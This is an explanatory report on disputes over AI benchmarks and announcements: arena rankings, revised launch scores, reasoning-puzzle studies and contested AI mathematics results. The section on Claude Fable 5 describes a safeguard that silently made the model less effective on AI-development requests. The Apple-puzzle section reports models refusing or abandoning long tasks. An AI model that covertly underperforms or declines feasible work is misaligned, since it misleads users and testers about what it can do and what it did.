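Private testing can also find a variant that voters really prefer. LMArena considers this a benefit, because a benchmark should help companies find their best model. It is an unfair advantage only if some companies get more chances than others. LMArena said that every company could test as many models as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine for Cohere since the start of 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues had counted four for Cohere, all tested for their own study, but had left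 out the separate ranking for models that interpret images. They found no private tests by academic laboratories and suspected that only some developers knew private testing was available.

The two sides' figures for open models are closer than they appear. LMArena accused the researchers of reporting that open models received only 8.8% of the site's data when the true figure was 40.9%. But the paper gives 8.9% for fully open models and another 29.7% for models whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, for a total of 38.6%.

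LMArena objected more convincingly to the claim that training on its data could improve a model's performance by 112%, because that figure came from a different test. In the experiment, the share of wins rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions with answers judged by another AI model. Rankings on ArenaHard closely match those on LMArena's main site, but a model trained to do well on one may not gain as much on the other.

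Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every score, including those from private tests, and to limit each company to a stated number of variants, for example three at a time. The site, now called Arena, has done neither. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still lets companies test several variants privately and withdraw them. If a company releases a tested model, Arena labels its score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. The label addresses the effect of luck, though Arena does not state how many votes are enough. Arena also keeps public lists of retired models and of changes to its method.

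### GPT-6 Astra's changing scores

OpenAI changed several scores for GPT-6 Astra and competing models in the hours after publishing its launch post on 3 September 2026. Forlini reconstructed the changes from archived copies of the page.

| Score | First version | Later that day | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
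| Astra, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |

Tier 4 has 43 problems, but two are public and do not count. Astra's score therefore corresponds to 40 of 41 problems, and Fable 5.1's went from 36 to 32 and then to 34. With so few problems, a change of two or four looks large as a percentage. OpenAI also raised the scores of two Anthropic models on a medical benchmark, so not all of its changes favoured its own model. OpenAI said that most tests vary by a few percentage points from run to run and that it had made the changes to give its best estimates.

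The tools and instructions around a model, called its harness, made a much bigger difference. OpenAI reported in its post that Astra scored 99.99% on ARC-AGI-3, the newest ARC Prize benchmark. ARC Prize measured 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness, but 63% with its standard one. Both results are accurate, and 63% was the best score of any publicly available model. Only the 63% can be fairly compared with the scores of other models that ARC Prize tested with its standard harness.

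OpenAI discloses that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", and its footnotes give further conditions for each test. But Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Forlini that the system card, a technical report on the model, had "barely any details" about the hallucination test and omitted even the number of questions. Without that number, readers cannot judge whether a change from 4.2% to 2% is meaningful. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by late changes, because companies are often still adjusting the model and the test settings. He suggested that companies report what they changed whenever they revise a score.

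### Hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Outside testers had a different problem with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, because a weaker model could answer some of their prompts. When Fable 5 detected certain requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, it passed them to Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user. It did the same with suspected attempts to copy its abilities by training another model on its answers.

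Another safeguard targeted the use of Fable 5 to develop advanced AI models. The model still answered, but Anthropic made it less effective without telling the user. The company described this in the system card but not in its launch post, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was worried about speeding up AI development and estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

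According to Fortune, critics objected that a tool should either do what a user asks or notify the user that it won't. The hidden safeguard also made poor results hard to interpret, because a tester could not tell whether Fable 5 lacked an ability or the safeguard was suppressing it. Although the safeguard affected a low share of traffic, it could affect much of a test of AI research skills, because such a test consists largely of the requests it targeted. Anthropic soon decided to make the safeguard visible, so testers can now at least count the affected answers.

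Visible safeguards also complicate scoring. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% (second place) to 55.56% (94th) when testers counted refusals as failures. The higher score is a better measure of the model's knowledge, but the lower one is closer to what a customer would get. On Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, but only 17.6% of those diverted to Opus 4.8. Its combined score of 22% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks, enough to make a noticeable difference when the leading models were only a point or two apart.

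### Who produces independent scores now

Epoch AI, ARC Prize, Arena and the firm Artificial Analysis publish scores or rankings that do not rely on the companies' own tests. These results can confirm part of a company's account and correct another part. For example, OpenAI emphasised mathematics when it launched Astra, and the model did lead in mathematics on Epoch's tests. But it trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 points to 167 on Epoch's scale, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

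These testers still depend on the companies for funding and access. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and gave ARC Prize free credits to test o3. Testers can also have little time with a model before its launch. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released the model on 24 July 2026, ARC Prize had only had time to run ARC-AGI-3 at one of its settings, where it scored 30.2%. Artificial Analysis already ranked the model first that day, according to Willison (2026). A few evaluators, including METR, have also had access to companies' internal data, but other researchers cannot repeat those checks.

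## Apple's challenge to reasoning models, and the errors found in it

By mid-2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek had all released reasoning models and reported strong benchmark results, such as OpenAI's score for o3 on FrontierMath. These language models write out their working before they answer, often trying several approaches and correcting some of their own mistakes. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, on problems whose answers a program can check. Some researchers saw the models as a significant step towards general artificial intelligence.

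A team at Apple challenged that view in June 2025. Critics soon found that some of the team's puzzles were impossible to solve. The best-known criticism was partly a joke and contained mathematical errors.

### The four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, argued that mathematics benchmarks are a poor test because models may have seen the questions in training. They used four puzzles that a tester can make harder by adding pieces:

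- **Tower of Hanoi:** n discs of different sizes sit on one of three pegs. The solver moves them all to another peg, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping:** n red and n blue checkers in a row, with one gap between the colours, swap sides by sliding and jumping.
- **River Crossing:** n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
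- **Blocks World:** the solver rearranges stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack.

The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek's R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, V3. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, which are short pieces of text. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

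On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, but once the puzzles passed a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure for Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack "generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds" and that current methods may face fundamental barriers.

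### Impossible puzzles and answers that don't fit

The clearest mistake was in River Crossing. The team used a two-seat boat for two or three pairs and a three-seat boat for any larger number. Mathematicians had already shown that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with three seats. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen pointed out that Apple had scored these cases as failures, so a model that correctly called the puzzle impossible would have got zero. The mistake put the tested models at a disadvantage, just as D-Wave's team had disadvantaged a neural network by counting sampling noise against it. But it did not cause the collapse, because most of the models had already failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

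The problem with Tower of Hanoi was different in that the answers become extremely long. Lawsen found that each move takes about ten tokens. Fifteen discs need 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 moves, so the list alone takes about 327,670 tokens, five times the limit.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of the 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
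| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

The list for 12 discs is the longest that fits within the limit, and it fits only if the model writes it once. Apple also told the model to write a complete list whenever it explored a solution in its working, and two copies of the 12-disc list would exceed the limit.

Lawrence Chan of the evaluation group METR repeated the Hanoi test for *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025) and found that some models didn't try to work out the list of moves. With nine or more discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm and then produced a wrong list without working through it. Claude Opus 4 often refused to attempt the list. This probably explains much of the drop in reasoning that Apple's team had called counterintuitive. Chan thought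 the team would have noticed if it had read more of the models' answers.

### The reply that was partly a joke

Lawsen's paper became the best-known reply to Apple. Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote most of it, but Lawsen had to remove the model's name from the author list because the preprint server does not allow AI authors. According to The Decoder, he later said he had meant it as a joke and that it was full of errors. A researcher then told him that reviewers regularly see conference submissions of about the same quality. In a post quoted by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*, Lawsen wrote that this was when he realised he had "messed up".

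The most important error was about the token limit. The first version assumed that a model must write out the full list of moves at every step, which would use up 64,000 tokens at about seven discs and seemed to explain Apple's results. Readers objected that models usually go straight to the final list, and Lawsen corrected the limit to 12 or 13 discs. The limit no longer explained why most models failed before nine, but he kept his conclusion, arguing that the models were choosing to stop early. He also disclosed that the bad assumption came from a human who commented on a draft. Claude's own draft had used the simpler and more accurate calculation.

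Lawsen also asked four models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, and reported "very high accuracy" using fewer than 5,000 tokens. He did not say how many attempts he made, and acknowledged that he could not afford enough of them for a proper sample. The standard program is widely published, so a model could reproduce it from its training data.

People kept taking the paper seriously long after Lawsen's admission. Shin (2025) presented it to a machine-learning journal club that November as the work of Anthropic researchers, and published a correction after a colleague at Anthropic pointed out the mistake.

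The joke also made it easier to dismiss Lawsen's correct criticism that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles were impossible. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a longtime critic of language models, called Lawsen's paper "error-ridden" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. He did not mention the impossible puzzles there or in his earlier list of seven objections to Apple's work, none of which he found compelling. Whatever Lawsen intended, anyone could have confirmed from the published mathematics that the puzzles were impossible.

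### The failure at eight discs

Marcus had a much better argument about Tower of Hanoi. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, he accepted that Apple should have dealt with the token limit for large towers, but pointed out that the models also failed at eight discs. The eight-disc solution has 255 moves and uses about 4% of the limit. He added that a model which succeeds with six discs and fails with eight is hard to trust, because users can't tell in advance how large a task it can handle.

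Shojaee and colleagues at Apple made the same point in a revised version of their paper, which removed towers of more than 12 discs and crossings with six or more pairs. They never plainly admitted that those crossings had been impossible, but wrote that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at that size. They reported that with eight discs the first wrong move typically came after about 40 moves, long before a model could run out of space.

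Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), at Spain's national research council, carried out the most detailed replication. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, they tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with ten trials of each puzzle. They removed the length problem in Tower of Hanoi by asking for only a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position the model had reached. Gemini still failed consistently from around eight discs. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four discs, often moving back and forth without making progress. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) kept to eight discs or fewer for the same reason, and put the limit for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 at roughly seven or eight.

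In River Crossing, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, and Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. That version takes 197 crossings but little planning, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time. The version with five pairs and a three-seat boat was the hardest because it has very few solutions.

Gemini also solved the three-pair version, which the models Apple tested had failed. This is better evidence against a general inability to handle such constraints, although Gemini is a different model and may have learned the puzzle in training. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues go too far when they write that Apple's poor results depended on unsolvable versions, since the failures began with solvable ones. Google's charitable arm partly funded the work, though the researchers say it had no role in the study.

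### Accumulated errors or failed reasoning?

Small errors can produce a sudden collapse when one wrong move spoils the answer. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will solve a five-disc tower in 73% of attempts, an eight-disc tower in 8%, and a ten-disc tower almost never. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes a similar explanation. It reports the same collapse when models list the opening moves for a ten-disc tower with labels shuffled to prevent them from reciting a memorised answer. The results fit a formula for accumulating random errors, which the paper presents as evidence against a failure of reasoning.

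A constant error rate can't be the full explanation, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs. If it solved 95% of those puzzles, the same error rate per move would give it about 66% with eight discs, but Apple found almost no correct answers there. The error rate per move must therefore rise as the tower grows. Shojaee and colleagues also removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's word choice by making it always pick the most likely next token. Its accuracy with eight discs fell from 18.2% to zero, so random word choice is not the main cause of the failures, though a model can still make mistakes without it.

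Chan and Marcus disagreed about what such failures mean. Chan argued that carrying out a thousand steps by hand is a poor test of reasoning. He wrote that he would also make mistakes in a list of 1,023 moves and would write a program instead, as the models did. Marcus replied that people invented computers to do repetitive calculations without errors, and that writing a known program doesn't show that a model understands the puzzle. He compared the test to a mathematics exam that doesn't allow software.

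Apple's results support Marcus on reliability, since a model that makes mistakes when following a given procedure needs outside checks. But they don't support the conclusion that the models can't reason in a general way, because a model that fails to carry out long, exact procedures may still solve many other kinds of problem.

Chan himself found better evidence for Apple's suspicion that models rely on memory. The models did much better on the three-pair crossing when he used one of its traditional names, "missionaries and cannibals" or "jealous husbands", instead of describing actors and agents. Sometimes they gave the right answer without reaching it in their working. Changing the names doesn't change the logic, so these results suggest that the models were partly recalling a published solution.

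### Later models and systems

In November 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reported that a system called MAKER had solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER combines many separate calls to language models, so its success doesn't show that one model could write the whole solution. But it makes Apple's talk of fundamental barriers less convincing, because it shows that good engineering can overcome the errors of individual models.

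Single models without tools still had trouble with long procedures in 2026. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that two leading models' accuracy collapsed on problems involving deep logic circuits. Letting them write and run code largely solved the problem. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and also reports sharp drops in accuracy as puzzles get longer.

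Those tests predate GPT-6 Astra, whose near-perfect FrontierMath score shows that the weakness Apple found in 2025 did not stop reasoning models from becoming very good at difficult mathematics. The score doesn't measure how many discs the model can move without a mistake.

### Apple's interest and the press

Apple had a reason to welcome doubts about reasoning models because it was behind its competitors in AI. The paper tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI but none of Apple's own. It also appeared just before Apple's annual developer conference, where observers expected the company's AI announcements to disappoint. The technology writer M.G. Siegler called the timing "fairly convenient" but did not suggest that the work was illegitimate. The blog post *We should not describe LRM's as "thinking"* (2025) suggested that Apple's name may also have helped the paper, noting how seriously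 developers were taking the results.

Other critics dismissed the paper because its first author, Parshin Shojaee, had been an intern at Apple. Marcus rightly objected that her internship had nothing to do with the quality of the work, and added that four of the six authors had doctorates. Marcus had a stake in the dispute because he had argued since 1998 that neural networks fail on unfamiliar problems, and the Apple team cited him. More than 150,000 people read his first essay on the paper, and the Guardian published an adaptation.

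The Guardian had already reported the findings on 9 June under the headline *Advanced AI suffers 'complete accuracy collapse' in face of complex problems* (2025), with the phrase "pretty devastating" in the subheading. Zvi Mowshowitz thought the experiments were fine but the presentation was not. In *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, he quoted a social media post with 12 million views which claimed that Apple had "proved" the models don't reason at all. Chan also blamed the people who had exaggerated the findings more than the researchers, whose paper he considered no worse than many conference submissions. Lawsen's reply is dated 10 June, and Chan was still finishing his on 11 June.

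## OpenAI's mathematics announcements and the mathematicians' objections

In June 2025 Apple's team questioned whether reasoning models could reliably work through simple puzzles. Within a year, an OpenAI model had settled a question that mathematicians had studied for decades. Mathematicians objected to four of OpenAI's announcements between October 2025 and October 2026, but they rarely disputed that the theorems were true. They complained that the company had presented old results as new, not credited people whose ideas the proofs used, or misdescribed how the work came about.

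### What a computer-checked proof settles

Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a proof-checking language. Leonardo de Moura first developed Lean in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving that software works correctly, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). The Simons Foundation explains in *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that Lean appeals to mathematicians because none of them can personally verify every result they rely on.

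The author first writes the theorem as code, with an exact definition of every term, and then writes out the proof. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author uses the definition of "even" to write the numbers as 2j and 2k, then rearranges 2j + 2k into 2(j + k), which also fits the definition. Lean accepts a line only if it follows from the definitions, earlier lines or theorems Lean has already checked. An author who cannot yet prove a step can write "sorry" instead, and Lean will accept the step without proof. Readers therefore check that no "sorry" remains in the proof, as the newsletter writer mvidmar explains.

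If Lean accepts such a proof, the theorem in the code is true, but someone still has to confirm that it is the theorem in the announcement. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* also covers this point. For example, the Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI took on in 2026, is about fluids with finite energy. Without that condition, one can easily write down a flow whose speed becomes infinite, so a Lean proof that left out the condition could be valid and still not solve the problem.

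Lean also cannot check whether somebody else thought of the argument first. Its code is long and often pedantic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so mathematicians still want a readable paper that explains the main idea and cites earlier work. In June 2026 the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) set out what mathematicians expect of research done with AI, including that people who publish such results verify them and cite their sources properly. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 3,000 mathematicians signed it.

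### Ten Erdős problems that already had answers

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted on X that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the Erdős Problems website, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Tokenfeed recounts. Bloom marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found published solutions that he had missed.

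Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, mocked it. As rivals, both had an interest in OpenAI's discomfort, but anyone could check the criticism against the older papers. Weil deleted his post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the model had found only existing solutions and added that such searches are hard.

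Bubeck had a point, since the search saved other mathematicians from working on problems that somebody had already solved. But GPT-5 had proved nothing new, and the credit belonged to the mathematicians who wrote the older papers. Bloom could correct the claim within days and with little effort because he already kept the list that Weil had misread.

OpenAI took more care in May 2026, when an unreleased model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI published the proof with comments from Bloom and other mathematicians, who also traced some of its ideas to earlier work. Timothy Gowers of Cambridge, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, wrote that no earlier AI proof had "come close" to meriting publication in a top journal, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces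 AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. OpenAI had solicited his comment, but Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto also called the result uniquely interesting among those that AI had produced on its own.

### Ten results from Astra

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten more results from an internal version of its next model, Astra. Quartz (2026) reported that they came with a 249-page manuscript and Lean proofs containing no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. People at OpenAI prepared the manuscript with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean.

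OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the problems "have seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Experts began to challenge this claim within days, and Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* had reported their objections by 7 August.

Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University objected to the result on sphere packing, which asks how much of a space equal balls can fill. Astra had lowered the proven upper limit for spaces with very many dimensions. Miller said the proof depends on an argument that he and a collaborator published in 2016 and that OpenAI's paper presented as its own. He accused the company of deliberately running "roughshod" over earlier work and said this pointed to research misconduct.

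If the argument was in Miller's paper, OpenAI should have cited it. Miller's evidence for a deliberate omission is weaker. A language model can reproduce an argument from its training data without any record of the source, and the staff who prepared the manuscript may not have recognised it. That would be careless, especially for a company that put its name to 249 pages of research, but not deliberate.

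Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge examined Astra's result that not every group is sofic, which answered a question mathematicians had asked since 1999. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if rearrangements of a finite set of objects can imitate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. The answer matters because Gábor Elek and Endre Szabó had proved several well-known conjectures for sofic groups, but nobody knew whether that covered all groups.

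Fournier-Facio was stunned at first, then read the proof as he would a person's. He and his colleagues found that its key step combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. The Alfréd Rényi Institute of Mathematics in Budapest wrote that the proof relies crucially on work by its researcher Gábor Kun, some of it with Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology. Kun had studied the finite networks that approximate a certain class of groups and shown that negligible changes give them a much simpler structure. Thom, who co-authored the 2019 paper, called Astra's argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

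The theorem was therefore new, but mathematicians had recently developed several of the ideas behind it. OpenAI could have defended its sentence on a narrow reading, because nobody had previously found a group that wasn't sofic. But most readers would have concluded that the subject had been stuck for ten years, when mathematicians had developed the tools for the solution during that time. Fournier-Facio thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper, and he blamed "the big PR machine" for the announcement.

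OpenAI changed the wording to make it more accurate. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. But nobody in the dispute had questioned the correctness. Those standards also include finding and citing earlier work, which Lean can't help with.

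Henry Yuen, a specialist in quantum computing theory, had a different complaint about another of the ten results. The result concerns games for two players who share entangled particles but cannot talk to each other. The theorem shows that if the players can't always win one game, their chance of winning many copies at once falls exponentially with the number of copies. Yuen wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the manuscript explained routine preparation at length, then introduced the crucial step deep in the fourth section as if it were obvious. He posted his analysis within about a day and asked experts who recognised the calculations to contact him. When authors don't point out the new idea, other people have to work out which parts are new and whom to credit for the rest.

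OpenAI also left out information that readers needed to judge the model. It said the tokens cost roughly $2,000. Scientific American took this as the total, while Willison (2026) took it as the limit for each problem. Willison added that the company had not disclosed how many problems it had tried without success. Solving ten problems out of ten would be much more impressive than solving ten out of a thousand.

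The experts who criticised the announcement soon built on the results. According to MathWorld's references, Fournier-Facio had posted a paper on another kind of non-sofic group by 20 August, and Kun and Thom had posted one of their own.

### Navier–Stokes and the rumour

The next dispute was about one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

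∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (its resistance to flow) and f an outside force. The left side of the main equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side gives the forces acting on it. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which are simpler to write but lack the viscosity that smooths the motion.

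Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a singularity or "blowup". The official problem has four versions, and a proof of any one wins the prize. In versions A and B, the statement to prove is that blowup never happens without an outside force, either in ordinary space (A) or in a space that repeats itself (B). In versions C and D, it is that blowup can happen when a smooth force acts on the fluid.

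On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. In the solution, a vortex spirals inward, stretches and speeds up without limit while its energy stays finite. OpenAI did not plan to claim the prize.

About 12 hours earlier, according to Quanta Magazine, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced related results with Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Buckmaster wrote that the collaboration was personal and that neither employer was officially involved. The two had used both companies' models, including OpenAI's coding tool Codex, to extend research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had produced singularities with rougher forces.

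| Equations | Outside force | Who proved that a singularity can form |
|---|---|---|
| Euler | Smooth | Buckmaster and Alpöge |
| Euler | None | OpenAI |
| Navier–Stokes | Smooth | OpenAI |
| Navier–Stokes | None | Neither |

Buckmaster and Alpöge believed they also had a proof for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker viscosity, but they held it back because Lean had not finished checking it.

Buckmaster published a statement about OpenAI along with the results. He alleged that the company began work on the problem only after receiving information about his and Alpöge's progress, Scientific American reported. He said OpenAI researchers first told him the model had needed little human help, then acknowledged on a call that a whole team was involved. According to Buckmaster, they also proposed that he write up the Navier–Stokes result without Alpöge, and one of them asked why he would ruin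 his career by going public. He added that he had not seen OpenAI's proof, did not know whether it had used his data and was not accusing anyone.

OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American, but its own *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) confirms the most important date. The effort began on 1 September, it says, after staff heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. The company assigned a new internal model to all the open Millennium problems and to easier ones such as Euler. Nearly 100 copies of the model, working together as agents, solved the Euler problem without a force in about 50 hours. The team then moved its agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and used Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. A group running about 10,000 agents at once found the proof 88 hours after the start, and checking it in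 Lean took another 17 hours.

That account supports part of Buckmaster's story, since people chose the target, moved the agents and directed the exchange of ideas. The model produced the proof, but not from the problem statement alone.

Buckmaster was also suspicious because OpenAI had used a smooth force, which he thought almost nobody else was trying. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because versions C and D of the official problem include a smooth force, and OpenAI says it assigned agents to all four versions. But even a vague rumour was useful, because it suggested that the problem was within reach when the company had to decide where to use its computing power. OpenAI told reporters that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort, according to Live Science.

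It remains unclear whether the model learned anything from the drafts that Buckmaster and Alpöge had put into Codex. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It says that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out. The timing makes it possible, since the pair made their breakthrough in mid-August and OpenAI began training the new model on 28 August, but no public evidence shows that it happened. OpenAI argues that the proofs differ significantly. Outsiders can check that claim, but only the company can examine its training data.

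The two sides also describe OpenAI's offer differently. OpenAI says it believed the pair had solved Navier–Stokes themselves, and that it proposed a simultaneous release in which it would recognise their priority. OpenAI has since recognised their priority on the Euler equations with a smooth force.

### What the hurry cost Buckmaster

Buckmaster and Alpöge had a Lean proof of their main Euler result on 22 August and wanted to spend weeks making it readable. On 3 September, Buckmaster told OpenAI that he didn't want to rush out a computer-checked proof with an unpolished paper, but five days later he and Alpöge had released theirs that way. Buckmaster apologised for the quality of the papers and described the Euler one as "AI slop".

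The haste secured their claim. The Next Web pointed out that anyone could check their Lean files while OpenAI had only described its proof on a press call. OpenAI released its paper and Lean code with its announcement, so it could no longer present the Euler work as following from its own. But specialists got a worse explanation of the mathematics, and the coverage focused on the quarrel. Axios, for example, ran the headline *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Buckmaster had hoped to start a discussion about how mathematicians should train students and assign credit now that a person and a language model could do such work in a month.

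He was also a customer of OpenAI while criticising its conduct. He paid for his group's AI tools from his research funds, and the OpenAI bill was large.

### Thom's question about his private chats

A few days later Andreas Thom raised a similar question about the August result on groups. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI再爆惊天丑闻* (2026), he and Kun had been working along the same lines as Astra's proof and had discussed unpublished details with ChatGPT for months. Thom wrote to two OpenAI researchers to ask whether the company had trained the model on those conversations and whether the model could look them up while solving the problem. One of them, Mark Sellke, replied in one line that this had not happened.

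Thom objected that the reply treated his two questions as one. On 29 June he had switched off the setting that allows OpenAI to train on his chats, but that did not affect earlier chats. Sellke's unqualified denial is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later statement about Navier–Stokes that it could not rule out the use of de-identified data. That statement was about Buckmaster and Alpöge, however, so it is not an admission about Thom.

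The evidence doesn't establish the article's accusation that OpenAI stole Thom's work. The key ideas were in the published papers of 2016 and 2019, and a model could have combined them without access to anyone's chats. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quoted a report that Anthropic's Fable had proved the same theorem in an ordinary chat. Fable had no access to ChatGPT conversations, but it produced its proof after OpenAI had announced the answer, so its proof is only weak support for OpenAI. An outside audit of the training data could answer Thom's first question, and logs of the model's run could answer his second.

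### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, one of the best-known living mathematicians, announced that he and 24 other Fields Medal winners had written a joint declaration on mathematics and AI (Tao, 2026). Its title, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", refers to a conflict between the technology industry and mathematics, as Howlett (2026) explains in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week.

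Gowers did not sign, and wrote an essay explaining why. In one of the replies that Proofs and Prompts published as *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the medallists' objections would "not age well". He accepted that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that mathematicians had already learned to live with computer-assisted proofs and with arguments too long for any one person to absorb, and that they could study and interpret an AI's proofs in the same way. His employer develops such systems, but his historical examples are sound. They don't address the complaints about credit, because people who used a computer in a proof still had to cite the mathematicians they borrowed from.

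### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 problems. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, reported the company's estimate that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. This time OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried, a figure whose absence Willison had noted in August. The model had worked on about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

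Only some of the results came with a Lean check. OpenAI had warned that the rest might contain errors, as Chen reported, and the first mistakes emerged within 24 hours. On 7 October the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong plus or minus sign, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. One of the three was about a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem.

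OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing some proofs, correcting some theorems, clarifying assumptions and replacing an outdated citation. The revisions and withdrawals affected 17 manuscripts, or 2.4% of the total. That figure is low, but it includes only the problems people had found in a day. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expected more errors to emerge.

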